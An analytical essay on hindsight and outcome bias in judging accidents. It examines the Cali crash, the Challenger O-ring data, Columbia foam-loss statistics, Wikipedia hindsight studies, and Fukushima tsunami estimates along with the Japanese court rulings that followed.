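The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, publishes the international standards for air accident investigation, known as Annex 13, and a separate investigation manual. Some training and guidance material for the industry deals with hindsight directly. *Principle 2. Local Rationality*, a piece of aviation safety guidance, shares Dekker's view and says that understanding events "requires an inside perspective". It claims only that people's actions make sense to them in most cases, which is more cautious than Dekker's claim.

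Training slides from Vietnam Airlines (2020) list hindsight bias among the limitations of accident investigation, but define it as selecting data that confirm a scenario decided in advance, which psychologists would call confirmation bias. The slides recommend combining data from several sources and using a rigorous method. This should help investigators avoid tunnel vision, but not the influence of knowing the outcome.

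### Whether investigators can do without counterfactuals

Other safety researchers think Dekker goes too far in criticising work that looks back from an accident to its causes. His 2015 book *Safety Differently* questions the value of such analysis on the grounds that the past does not fully determine the future. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), Andrew Hopkins of the Australian National University responds to the book and defends the psychologist James Reason against Dekker. Reason is known for the "Swiss cheese model", in which an organisation's defences are like slices of cheese with holes in them, and an accident happens when a hazard passes through a hole in every slice.

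Hopkins replies that investigators look for "but-for" causes, conditions without which the accident would not have happened, and do not need to find something that made it inevitable. Every claim that something is a but-for cause is counterfactual. An accident has an infinite number of such causes, including the fact that an injured worker came to work that day, so Hopkins tells investigators to concentrate on those that somebody can control.

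Hopkins is right that investigators need counterfactuals to identify causes. Woods and Cook rely on the same idea when they describe accidents as the result of small failures, "each necessary but only jointly sufficient". Dekker also concedes in his 2002 paper that counterfactuals may help people find ways to prevent future accidents. For example, the pilots in the Cali crash had not noticed that the speedbrakes were still out, so the NTSB, in its *Safety Recommendation* (1996), asked the FAA to study automatic retraction for existing planes and require it on newly certified ones.

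Dekker's remaining, narrower claim is that a counterfactual doesn't explain why people acted as they did. Hopkins can agree with this too. He points out that Reason's model requires investigators to look for the causes of an error, such as a badly lit dial.

Hopkins also argues that hindsight biases people when they assign blame but is a virtue when they want to prevent accidents. This overstates its value for prevention. He writes that prevention "does not require that we predict the future", but an airline that can't fix everything has to estimate which problems are most likely to cause another crash. Banning late runway changes and keeping beacons on the display would each have removed a but-for cause of the Cali crash. If hindsight makes the runway change look more dangerous than it is, the airline may choose the less useful remedy.

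### Warnings that people understood

Local rationality is a better defence for people who missed a warning than for people who understood one and carried on. An inquiry can criticise the second group without relying on hindsight if evidence from the time shows what they knew.

The cockpit recording from Cali shows some of what the pilots knew at the time. Less than three minutes before the crash, the first officer asked, "where are we?" and the captain soon asked, "what happened here?" When the first officer then suggested turning back towards Tulua, the captain replied, "hell no, let's press on". The pilots knew they were confused about their position and continued to descend, so Aeronautica Civil had good reason to criticise them for not breaking off the approach. It had less reason to criticise them for not recognising that a mountain was ahead, since it found no evidence that they knew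 this before the alarm.

### Whether the method protects managers

Dekker worries that blaming front-line staff protects their organisations. He cites a 1994 military helicopter crash in Scotland that killed 29 people. The official inquiry found the dead pilots grossly negligent and, by his account, did not seriously examine possible faults in the aircraft.

But Dekker's own principle could also protect managers from blame, because they too have limited knowledge and conflicting goals. An investigator who applied it at every level might explain every decision and hold nobody responsible. Reiman and Rollenhagen note that a "no-blame" approach conflicts with the belief that people should be accountable, and point to Reason's idea of a "just culture", which tries to separate reasonable from unreasonable blame.

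Applying the principle only to front-line staff would be unfair to managers. Dekker sees human error as a symptom of deeper problems in an organisation, but investigators usually identify those problems after the accident too. Woods and Cook write that all complex systems contain hidden failures, which only rarely combine to cause an accident. An unrepaired defect in a manager's files may therefore predict a crash no better than a broken rule in a cockpit. To show that the helicopter inquiry missed something important, Dekker repeats a newspaper's figure of 160 reported cases since 1994 in which helicopter controls moved without a command. He does not give the number of flights or say how many of the cases came before the crash, so the figure cannot show what anyone should have concluded at the time.

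## The Challenger and Columbia shuttle losses

NASA lost two space shuttles, each with seven astronauts aboard. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, and Columbia broke up over Texas while returning to Earth in February 2003. In both cases, the fault behind the disaster had appeared on earlier flights that landed safely. NASA kept records of those flights, so researchers can count how often the supposed warning occurred when nothing went wrong.

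### Signals and noise

The debate about missed warnings is older than the shuttle. In *Pearl Harbor*, Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) asked how the United States could have been so unprepared for Japan's 1941 attack when its intelligence services could read top-secret Japanese codes. Some people suspected criminal negligence, and others suspected a deliberate plot. Wohlstetter argued that before the attack, the signals pointing to Pearl Harbor were mixed with noise, information that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. People looking back know which signals mattered and can ignore the noise.

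A signal surrounded by noise may still be informative, and an analyst can try to estimate how informative it is. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which returns to Pearl Harbor, describes an analyst who starts with probabilities for several scenarios, revises them as signals arrive, and must decide whether to raise the alarm or wait. The analyst must also account for dependence between signals. Wohlstetter's argument is therefore a reason to calculate what the evidence supported at the time, and it does not excuse everyone who missed the signal.

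### Two explanations of Challenger

The shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, built in segments with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. On Challenger's last flight, hot gas leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for such damage.

President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's summary in *System Effects*, the Commission's 1986 report blamed a "flawed decision-making process" in which managers tended to solve problems among themselves, so senior administrators did not know how serious the O-ring problem was. The Commission also thought managers had taken growing risks, apparently "because they got away with it the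 last time".

Vaughan disagrees with much of this. She writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage, so the question is why they thought it was safe to fly. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she presents the launch as a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct.

Her explanation is the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept departures from their own standards as normal. At NASA it happened through official procedures. When a flight came back with a damaged O-ring, NASA formally acknowledged a possible danger. Engineers reviewed the evidence and concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, managers accepted the risk, and the next shuttle flew. The next time, engineers compared the damage with what they had accepted before instead of with the original design, so the limit could move a long way without anyone deciding on a large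 change.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA first raised the joint to Criticality 1 on a list that ranked parts by the consequences of their failure. It later lowered the rating to Criticality 1-R, which meant that the joint had a backup, and closed out the problem in its reporting system the month before the launch.

Senior administrators reviewed each launch, but they depended on the project's engineers for information and analysis. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Each level of review received the conclusion that the level below had reached, so nobody had to hide anything.

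Vaughan describes the signals engineers received as mixed, weak or routine. Signals were mixed when a flight with O-ring damage was followed by flights with less damage or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. They were weak when the damage went beyond the accepted range but came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. They were routine when damage happened so often that the machine seemed to be working as expected.

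A flight in January 1985 produced a weak signal that cold could impair the O-rings. The shuttle had stood on the launch pad through three nights of unprecedented cold, and after the flight engineers found that hot gas had eroded one O-ring and reached the second, blackening the putty between them. The joint had nearly failed. But the second O-ring was undamaged, and engineers thought Florida was unlikely to get that cold again, so they put off collecting better data on O-rings at low temperatures.

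These categories describe how the evidence looked to engineers, not how well it could predict failure. If O-ring damage is common on safe flights, its likelihood ratio is low, and engineers had some reason to discount it. They had much less reason to discount the damage from the cold January 1985 launch. They had done so partly because they thought such cold was unlikely to recur, and that argument no longer applied once the forecast for Challenger's launch was 31°F.

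Normalization of deviance is also hard to use as a warning sign. Vaughan writes that every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, so NASA must have accepted a great many that never caused an accident. Other organisations may also accept anomalies for decades without a disaster.

Vaughan's best evidence is that NASA lost a second shuttle after a very similar history, even though it had transferred or retired the managers whose decisions the Rogers Commission criticised. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed with her that the causes lay in the organisation, but this is not independent support, because, as NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that compares the two accidents. NASA completed 87 missions between the accidents, and Vaughan concedes that people looking back after Columbia see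 the failures of the post-Challenger reforms and tend to lose sight of the mistakes those reforms prevented.

### What the O-ring record could predict

On the evening before Challenger's launch, people from NASA and from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a three-hour teleconference about the cold. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989; introduction reprinted in Cherry, *Challenger*) describes the discussion. The participants had a plot of O-ring damage against temperature that showed seven flights, all with damage. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had the most damage, but one of the warmest, at 75°F, had the second most. The points formed a rough U shape, and the participants concluded that the record contained no evidence of a temperature effect.

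The people who made the plot left out 16 flights with no damage because they thought those flights gave no information about the effect of temperature. Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 flights, and counting them gives a different impression.

| Temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be only 1 in 253. That figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because someone who has seen the data can choose a cutoff that makes the pattern look stronger. But Dalal and colleagues used the exact temperatures and also found strong evidence of an effect.

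Leaving out the undamaged flights was a case of selection on the outcome, though here it hid a real pattern instead of exaggerating one.

Dalal and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. In its simplest form the equation is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + bT

where p is the probability that an O-ring is damaged and T is the temperature. Fitting this to Simonoff's figures, with six O-rings on each flight, gives a = 5.085 and b = −0.1156. The estimated chance of damage to each O-ring is then about 5% at 70°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F.

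A damaged O-ring would not necessarily destroy the shuttle, since boosters had come back with damage before. Dalal and colleagues therefore separately estimated the probability that a joint would fail catastrophically. Their estimate was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature at Challenger's launch, and at least 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

The 13% estimate depends on conditions that no shuttle had experienced. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, say the crux of the problem is the "enormous extrapolation" from flights at 53°F to 81°F down to a launch at 31°F. A curve that fits the warmer flights well could be badly wrong 22 degrees below the coldest of them. This uncertainty was hardly a reason to launch, because both the data and the physics pointed towards more damage in the cold. Thiokol itself had told NASA that night that colder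 O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat.

Dalal and colleagues also knew how the flight had ended, which may have influenced how they built their model. But they didn't have to search through dozens of possible causes for one that fitted, because the participants in the teleconference had already asked whether cold would damage the O-rings. The figures needed for a better answer existed that evening. The O-ring record therefore had predictive value before the launch, although nobody could have been confident of a figure as exact as 13%.

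The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared launching shuttles with known problems to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the comparison was possible only in hindsight, because people who play Russian roulette know they may be about to die, and NASA's managers did not see the risk that way. The objection is fair about what the managers believed, but Feynman's comparison was close to the actual odds at 31°F. One bullet in six chambers gives a 17% chance of death, and when Dalal and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in their estimate, the average was at least 16%.

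### The engineers who objected

Some people at the teleconference reached the right conclusion without a regression. They recommended waiting until the temperature rose above 53°F, the lowest at any earlier launch, because the flight at that temperature had the most O-ring damage. The engineer Roger Boisjoly said temperature was "indeed a discriminator". Thiokol still advised NASA to launch on schedule, saying that the temperature data were "not conclusive" for predicting whether gas would blow past the main O-ring.

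Hindsight bias cannot explain these objections, since the engineers made them before the Challenger launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that booster engineers had earlier documented their escalating concern, although the dominant view among managers was, in one manager's words, that "we were just eroding rubber O-rings".

Vaughan acknowledges that engineers objected. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains her view that NASA had come to see the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning after each repair. The engineers who warned about the cold did not have enough data to change the managers' minds. Technical experts had also helped establish the belief that some damage was safe, by analysing it after earlier flights and finding it acceptable, so those who objected the night before the launch were arguing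 against years of official conclusions.

This convincingly explains why the engineers lost the argument, but it doesn't show that their evidence was weak. They lacked test data partly because the work had been a low priority for a year, and the plot in front of them omitted more than two-thirds of the flights. Dalal and colleagues argue that proof that it was unsafe to launch could only have been a probability, and many at NASA distrusted probabilities. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability: "Statistics don't count for anything."

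The reasons for an objection are stronger evidence than the objection itself, because engineers may also have objected before launches that went well. Boisjoly and his colleagues gave a specific reason and a specific limit, and anyone with the flight records could have checked both that evening.

### Counting the foam

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. During Columbia's last launch, a piece broke off the left bipod ramp, a hand-formed block of foam where the tank joined the orbiter, which carried the crew. The piece hit the left wing 81.9 seconds into the flight and made a hole that let in hot gas during re-entry 16 days later. NASA's design rules allowed no debris to come off the critical part of the tank, apart from some normal wear caused by heat, so foam loss on earlier flights had clearly violated these rules.

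The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available images, and of loss from the left bipod ramp on 7 of the 72 missions with usable images of that area. Both counts include Columbia's last flight. Excluding it leaves 64 other flights with foam loss and 6 with loss from the left bipod ramp, which can be used to calculate a rough likelihood ratio for each precursor.

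| Precursor | Columbia's last flight | Other flights with usable images | Likelihood ratio | Share of flights with the precursor that ended in a foam disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any visible foam loss | 1 of 1 | 64 of 78 (82%) | 1.2 | 1 of 65 (1.5%) |
| Foam loss from the left bipod ramp | 1 of 1 | 6 of 71 (8.5%) | 11.8 | 1 of 7 (14%) |

Learning that a flight had lost some foam barely changes the estimate of its risk, which rises from 1 in 79 to 1 in 65. The Board thought foam might have come off on every mission, in which case the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1. Learning that foam had come off the left bipod ramp raises the estimate from 1 in 72 to 1 in 7. A critic who says that NASA ignored foam on flight after flight and a defender who says that foam was normal disagree about how to define the precursor, and both may be describing the record accurately.

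The ratio of 11.8 is very uncertain because it depends on a single disaster. If "disaster" means the loss of any shuttle, Challenger counts too, so the bipod ramp was involved in only one of two losses and the ratio falls to about 6.

A larger difficulty is that an investigator who knows the cause can define the precursor to fit it. The investigator could count only large pieces from the left bipod ramp that hit the front edge of the wing, and would probably find no earlier flight that matched. The likelihood ratio would then be infinite, but only because the supposed warning was a description of the accident itself. A fair definition should be one that people used, or had good reason to use, before the accident.

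The bipod ramp passes this test reasonably well. NASA had been tracking foam loss there since 1983. In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last launch, a 12-inch piece of foam came off the ramp as Atlantis launched and tore a hole three inches deep in the insulation on a booster. A group that reviewed launch photographs recommended classing the event as an In-Flight Anomaly, which would have obliged NASA to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers had used that classification for every earlier bipod loss they knew about, but not for this one. They asked for an explanation by a date after the next launch, and then allowed the deadline to be moved until after Columbia's flight.

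The Board calls the October event a "strong signal", but only "in retrospect". Critics don't need hindsight to fault the managers' response, because it departed from NASA's own practice and the managers knew that at the time. It is harder to say whether the event also showed that a disaster was likely. Before Columbia's last flight, six flights were known or later found to have lost foam from the left bipod ramp, and all six had landed safely. If each such loss carried a 39% chance of disaster, six safe landings in a row would still have had a 5% chance, so the landings rule out only higher risks. By the same calculation, 64 safe flights with foam loss of any kind rule out a risk above about 5% per flight.

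Managers knew less than the Board did. Nobody had noticed two of the six earlier losses until the Board asked NASA to review its images. In October 2002, NASA's safety office told managers there was a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area on the next flight. That calculation, which the Board called "sleight-of-hand", left out three known losses, made no allowance for flights without good images, and treated the right bipod ramp as being as likely to lose foam as the left, though it had never been seen to lose any. The Board's own count implies a chance of about 90%.

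The Board also concluded that a pattern that looked suspicious in hindsight was probably a bias in the sample. Five of the seven known bipod losses had happened on Columbia's flights, and the Board nearly took this as proof that NASA had failed to spot a trend. It then realised that cameras had photographed the bipod on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but on only about half of the other shuttles' missions.

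That explanation probably accounts for only part of the pattern. If bipod losses had been spread at random over all 113 missions, the chance of Columbia having five or more of the seven would have been about 1%. If they had been spread at random over only the missions with images, the chance would have been about 5%. Columbia's share is still high by the second measure, but not so high that NASA's engineers should obviously have noticed.

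Near the end of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed other problems it had found while investigating explanations that proved unrelated to the accident. It called them "weak signals" of possible future trouble. Because the Board wrote the list in advance, later readers can count both the items that led to harm and those that did not, which nobody can do with warnings chosen after a disaster.

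### Near misses

Managers approved the launch that followed the October 2002 foam loss partly because earlier foam losses had not led to disaster. According to a slide prepared for their meeting, the orbiter had not suffered dangerous damage from foam in 112 flights, including three with known losses from a bipod ramp. Most of those flights provided very little evidence of what a large piece from the ramp could do. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised managers for using past success to justify future flights without any engineering analysis.

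Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people reason this way more generally. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. In their experiments, participants showed outcome bias in the manager's favour, rating managers whose missions had escaped disaster by luck much as they rated managers whose missions had succeeded.

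A second experiment tested how people use information about near misses. Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on failures, but gave only some of them a paragraph about earlier near misses. The participants who read the paragraph made riskier choices.

Becoming somewhat more confident after a safe flight is reasonable. As an invented example, suppose engineers think the chance of disaster after a bipod foam loss is either 2% or 20%, and consider both equally likely, so their average estimate is 11%. Four safe landings after such losses, the number NASA knew about before Columbia's last flight, should lower that average to about 7.5%. This is still a very high risk, and managers who treat those landings as proof of safety are drawing far too strong a conclusion from them.

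A near miss may also reveal a danger that a simple count of safe landings ignores. In December 1988, debris from a booster hit Atlantis during launch and knocked off one of the tiles that protected it from the heat of re-entry. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander later told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that without the plate the heat might have burned through. The safe landing counts in the shuttle's favour, even though the location of the missing tile shows that slightly worse luck could have killed the crew.

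*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action, using hazards such as hurricanes and storms that threaten oil rigs. People who see only that a hazard did no harm find it less threatening, but those who also learn how close it came to causing harm are more likely to take precautions.

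During the 1988 flight, Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the shuttle for damage with a camera, and NASA later switched to a better material for the part of the booster that had shed the debris. In 2003, managers declined to have Columbia's crew inspect the shuttle or to request images of it in orbit. The Board describes the 1988 strike as another strong signal "in retrospect", which overstates the similarity, because the 1988 debris was not foam and NASA had dealt with its source. The comparison is more useful as evidence about how to respond to a strike. An inspection would have been sensible in 2003 even if the risk was low, because managers could have learned a lot from it with little effort.

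Outcome bias can therefore hide a real warning before an accident and make a harmless lapse look damning after one. The losses of bipod foam before 2003 seemed acceptable because the shuttles landed, and afterwards even ordinary foam loss could look reckless. Neither reaction shows what a large piece of foam would do if it hit the front edge of the wing. NASA had never tested this, although foam had repeatedly come off the tank.

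## The Fukushima nuclear accident

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The running reactors had shut down as designed but still needed cooling, and the water disabled most of the backup generators and switchgear that powered the cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

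Much of what people wrote about the plant before the accident survives. Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, so researchers can compare how volunteers described the plant before and after March 2011. The Japanese government and TEPCO had also estimated the tsunami danger in writing years earlier, and Japanese courts have repeatedly decided what people were required to do in response.

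### The plant's Wikipedia article

*I knew it all along*, a dissertation by von der Beck (2018), includes several of the experiments on written hindsight. In the earliest, from 2014, she and two colleagues gave German and Vietnamese readers an article about the plant, in either its version from before the accident or its version from eight weeks into it. Readers of the later version rated the disaster as more likely, more inevitable and more foreseeable. But the researchers had not asked for readers' opinions beforehand, so they could not tell whether the article had added to a bias that readers already had.

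A larger experiment tested 446 people from Germany, Japan, Singapore, Sweden, the United States and Vietnam, all of whom had already heard of the disaster. They rated how likely it had been from 1 to 11, read one of the two versions, and rated it again. Before reading, the two groups gave similar average ratings of 6.08 and 6.31. Afterwards, readers of the old version averaged 6.02 and readers of the later one averaged 7.23 (d = 0.40). The later version also raised ratings of foreseeability by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not affect ratings of inevitability.

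When von der Beck and her colleagues repeated the experiment with 59 Americans and 85 Vietnamese, only the Americans responded to the later version. Their average foreseeability rating was 3.54 after the later version and 2.69 after the old one, while the Vietnamese averages were 3.43 and 3.30. She suggests that people in Vietnam, who live closer to Japan, may already have settled on an explanation of the disaster. That is a guess, and the safest conclusion is that such an article affects only some readers.

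The later version described the accident and its possible causes in detail. Most of the added information, such as the risks of that type of reactor, had been public before March 2011, but nobody had put it in the article. A reader who learns that specialists already knew of weaknesses in the reactor has some reason to think an accident was foreseeable, so part of the rise in the ratings may be justified.

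The editors were looking for an explanation of the accident, so they had little reason to add facts that had made the plant look safe. Even if every sentence they added was true and properly sourced, the article as a whole would still give readers a poor idea of how the plant had looked in February 2011. Readers who never saw the earlier version have no way to notice this, so they can take on the editors' hindsight without trying to explain the accident themselves.

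### Disasters and other events

To find out how common this is, von der Beck and four colleagues examined German Wikipedia articles on 33 events in six categories: elections, official decisions, personal decisions, disasters, sports events and scientific discoveries. For each event, they took the last version of the article from before the event, the first version that reported it, and the version from eight weeks later. Ten coders, who did not know what the study was testing, rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each version suggested that a particular event was likely to happen.

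Only the articles on disasters became more suggestive. For these, the version accounted for about half of the relevant variation in the ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.54). This is a large effect, but it comes from just six disasters. The first versions to report a disaster were no more suggestive than the versions from before it. The rise appeared only in the versions from eight weeks later, so the bias came with the explanations that editors added over those weeks, not with the news alone.

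Very little of this was explicit. The coders also counted phrases such as "it was not surprising that", and found fewer than one per article on average, with no increase over time. In a computer count, however, words to do with causes, certainty and insight rose from 3.15% of the text before the event to 3.49% eight weeks after it. This rise did not differ reliably between categories of event, which fits poorly with the coders' finding that disasters differed from the other categories.

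The coders knew that the accident had happened, which may have led them to see warnings in the text. Von der Beck and her colleagues tried to address this problem with a laboratory experiment. They gave 176 people the same eleven invented newspaper articles about a dam in Spain, told some of them that the dam had collapsed, and asked everyone to write an encyclopedia entry that followed Wikipedia's rules. Three new coders rated the entries by people who knew of the collapse at 2.49 and the others at 1.92, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Groups of three wrote entries that were as biased as those by people working alone.

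Writers who knew of the collapse estimated its chance at 21.7% on average, compared with 7.1% for those who did not, and writers who gave higher estimates tended to produce more suggestive entries. This makes it more plausible that the bias was in the text but does not prove it, because an entry that mentioned the collapse would also have told the coders about it.

A third experiment tested the effect on readers who knew nothing about an event beforehand. It used the 2009 accident at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant in Siberia, which killed 75 people. One group of participants read a general description of the plant, a second also learned that the accident had happened and what caused it, and a third read the Wikipedia article as it stood eight weeks after the accident.

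| Average rating | Not told of the accident | Told of the accident | Read the later article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 17.5% | 18.5% | 25.8% |
| Inevitability, from 1 to 5 | 2.36 | 2.82 | 3.27 |
| Foreseeability, from 1 to 5 | 1.96 | 2.08 | 2.32 |

Learning of the accident hardly changed estimates of its probability, while reading the article seems to have raised them by several points. However, the only statistically significant difference between the last two groups was in inevitability. The article also contained far more information than the short notice of the accident, and no group read an equally detailed account that included the reasons for thinking the plant safe. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the article's slant from the effect of its detail.

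Wikipedia articles can also show less hindsight bias than individuals. In *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2020) surveyed people before and after a state election and had others rate the matching versions of the Wikipedia article. The people surveyed showed hindsight bias, while the statistical analysis substantially supported the conclusion that the article had none. But this was a single election, and elections were already among the categories in which the coders had found no bias. The result does not mean that Wikipedia is a better guide than individual memory to whether a disaster was foreseeable.

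Von der Beck and her colleagues thought the difference might be due to Wikipedia's rules, which require editors to use verifiable facts from reliable sources and leave out their own opinions. In *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work*, Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2023) tested this idea among others in one field study and three experiments, and found no support for it. Texts were more biased when there was a greater need to explain an event and when writers had more information about its causes. Nestler, Oeberst and Meuer have also run an experiment with 164 participants on whether giving authors specific strategies for avoiding hindsight bias makes their articles less biased.

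If Meuer and colleagues are right, official accident reports should be especially prone to the bias, because investigators have to explain a disaster and have more information about its causes than encyclopedia editors do.

### The tsunami estimates

*Postdiction*, a paper on how later events change what people think they saw or knew earlier, suggests that hindsight bias may explain why accusers and accused see a nuclear accident differently. Von der Beck and her colleagues also point out that newspapers often call a disaster foreseeable afterwards, even though no articles warned of it beforehand. But specialists had written about the danger at Fukushima before the accident, mostly in technical documents that few outsiders read.

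The most important public document dates from July 2002. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, assessed the risk of "tsunami earthquakes", which produce much larger waves than their shaking would suggest. It concluded that one of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, the deep-sea trench that runs past Fukushima. It counted three such earthquakes in the previous 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. If they strike at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

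P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the average interval between them. An interval of 133 years gives a 20% chance in 30 years for the whole trench. For any one stretch, such as the sea off Fukushima, the Headquarters put the interval at about 530 years, which gives a chance of about 6%.

TEPCO was then relying on a different calculation, its 2002 estimate that a tsunami would reach at most 5.7 metres. The estimate used a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that did not include a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. The four reactors that later suffered the worst damage stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

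In 2006, Japan's nuclear regulator told operators to check their plants against new seismic guidelines. As part of that work, TEPCO's engineers asked a subsidiary to calculate the tsunami that an earthquake like the one of 1896 would cause if it struck off Fukushima. In March 2008, the subsidiary reported a tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. That July, Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the question instead of starting work on protection. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

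Geologists had also found sand that a tsunami had carried far inland in 869. In 2009, the seismologist Yukinobu Okamura asked at a meeting of the regulator's expert panel why TEPCO's safety review did not account for that tsunami.

In July 2012, a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" that "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". It found that since 2006 both TEPCO and the regulators had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. Engineers calculated the 15.7-metre figure before the accident, so hindsight cannot have inflated it. But the commissioners knew the outcome, which could have affected their view of how seriously executives should have taken the figure.

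The public learned of the 2008 calculation only in August 2011, so Wikipedia's editors could not have used it eight weeks after the accident. Their article at that point made the disaster seem more foreseeable without including some of the best evidence that it was foreseeable.

### Reasons for doubting the estimate

TEPCO's executives later argued that the 15.7-metre figure was a trial calculation based on an unproven assumption. The 400 years of records contained no known tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, and some seismologists thought the geology of the southern part of the trench made one less likely there. In 2003, the Headquarters itself graded its confidence in the location and probability of these earthquakes as C on a scale from A to D. The government's disaster management council then left a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima out of its planning for that coast.

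Hindsight also makes the 2008 figure look more accurate than it was. The water rose to roughly 11.5 to 15.5 metres around the damaged reactors, close to what the engineers had calculated, but they had assumed a different kind of earthquake that released about a tenth of the energy. They had calculated that water would come over the site mainly from the south, whereas the real tsunami also came straight over the eastern side. The two heights are similar partly by coincidence, and the similarity makes the estimate seem more reliable than anyone could have known it to be in 2008.

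These were good reasons to doubt the estimate, but they did not make the danger negligible. Learned Hand's formula for negligence, which Japanese courts do not use, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, which can be roughly calculated here. A court later put the loss to TEPCO at about 13.3 trillion yen. If such an earthquake strikes once in 530 years and causes a loss of that size, the expected loss is about 25 billion yen a year. If the Headquarters had only one chance in five of being right, the expected loss would still be about 5 billion yen a year. The size of the loss is known from hindsight, but it was already clear after Chernobyl that a meltdown would be extremely expensive.

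On those figures, fitting watertight doors and moving some electrical equipment to higher ground would probably have been worth the money, even for a sceptic. A sea wall is a harder case, because TEPCO's staff thought one would take about four years to build and cost tens of billions of yen. Shutting the plant until the wall was finished would have cost far more.

Muto's request for further study was therefore a defensible way to decide about the wall. The lack of any interim protection during the study is harder to defend. According to testimony at the later criminal trial, TEPCO's own tsunami specialists had thought the company would have to take the 2002 assessment into account.

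### How the courts answered

Under Japanese law, a nuclear operator must compensate victims whether or not it was careless. Foreseeability therefore mattered most in lawsuits against the state and cases against TEPCO's former executives.

| Ruling | Who was accused | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, September 2019 | Three former executives, in a criminal trial | Acquitted | The 2002 assessment was not reliable enough to require a shutdown |
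| Supreme Court, June 2022 | The state, sued by evacuees | Not liable | A sea wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have prevented the accident |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Five former directors, sued by shareholders | Four ordered to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen | The assessment was reliable enough to require action, and waterproofing could have prevented the accident |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Two of the three former executives | Acquittals upheld | They could not have recognised a realistic possibility of a tsunami above 10 metres |
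| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | The former directors, on appeal | Not liable | The assessment did not make such a tsunami foreseeable enough to create a duty |

Prosecutors twice declined to bring criminal charges, but a panel of citizens overruled them. Three executives were charged with negligence causing injury and the deaths of 44 people, mostly hospital patients who died during or after the evacuation. One of the executives, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, died in 2024, before the Supreme Court ruled.

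The two Tokyo District Court rulings differ partly because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and a civil judgment does not. But the judges also considered different precautions. The lawyers acting as prosecutors argued that the executives should have stopped the reactors until the plant was protected, since a wall begun in 2008 might not have been ready in time. The judges in the shareholders' case considered waterproofing, which TEPCO could have finished sooner and at much lower cost.

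A smaller risk is enough to justify a cheaper precaution, so the two courts were answering slightly different questions. A tsunami that comes once in 530 years may be foreseeable enough to require watertight doors but not a shutdown.

The judges also disagreed about the evidence. The district court in the shareholders' case held that directors could not ignore an assessment by a government body that had brought leading experts together. The Tokyo High Court gave more weight to doubts about the assessment. It also reasoned that prevention would have required stopping the reactors, so the directors would have needed a stronger warning to act. That conclusion follows fairly easily if TEPCO had to choose between a shutdown and doing nothing, but it could have begun waterproofing while the reactors were running.

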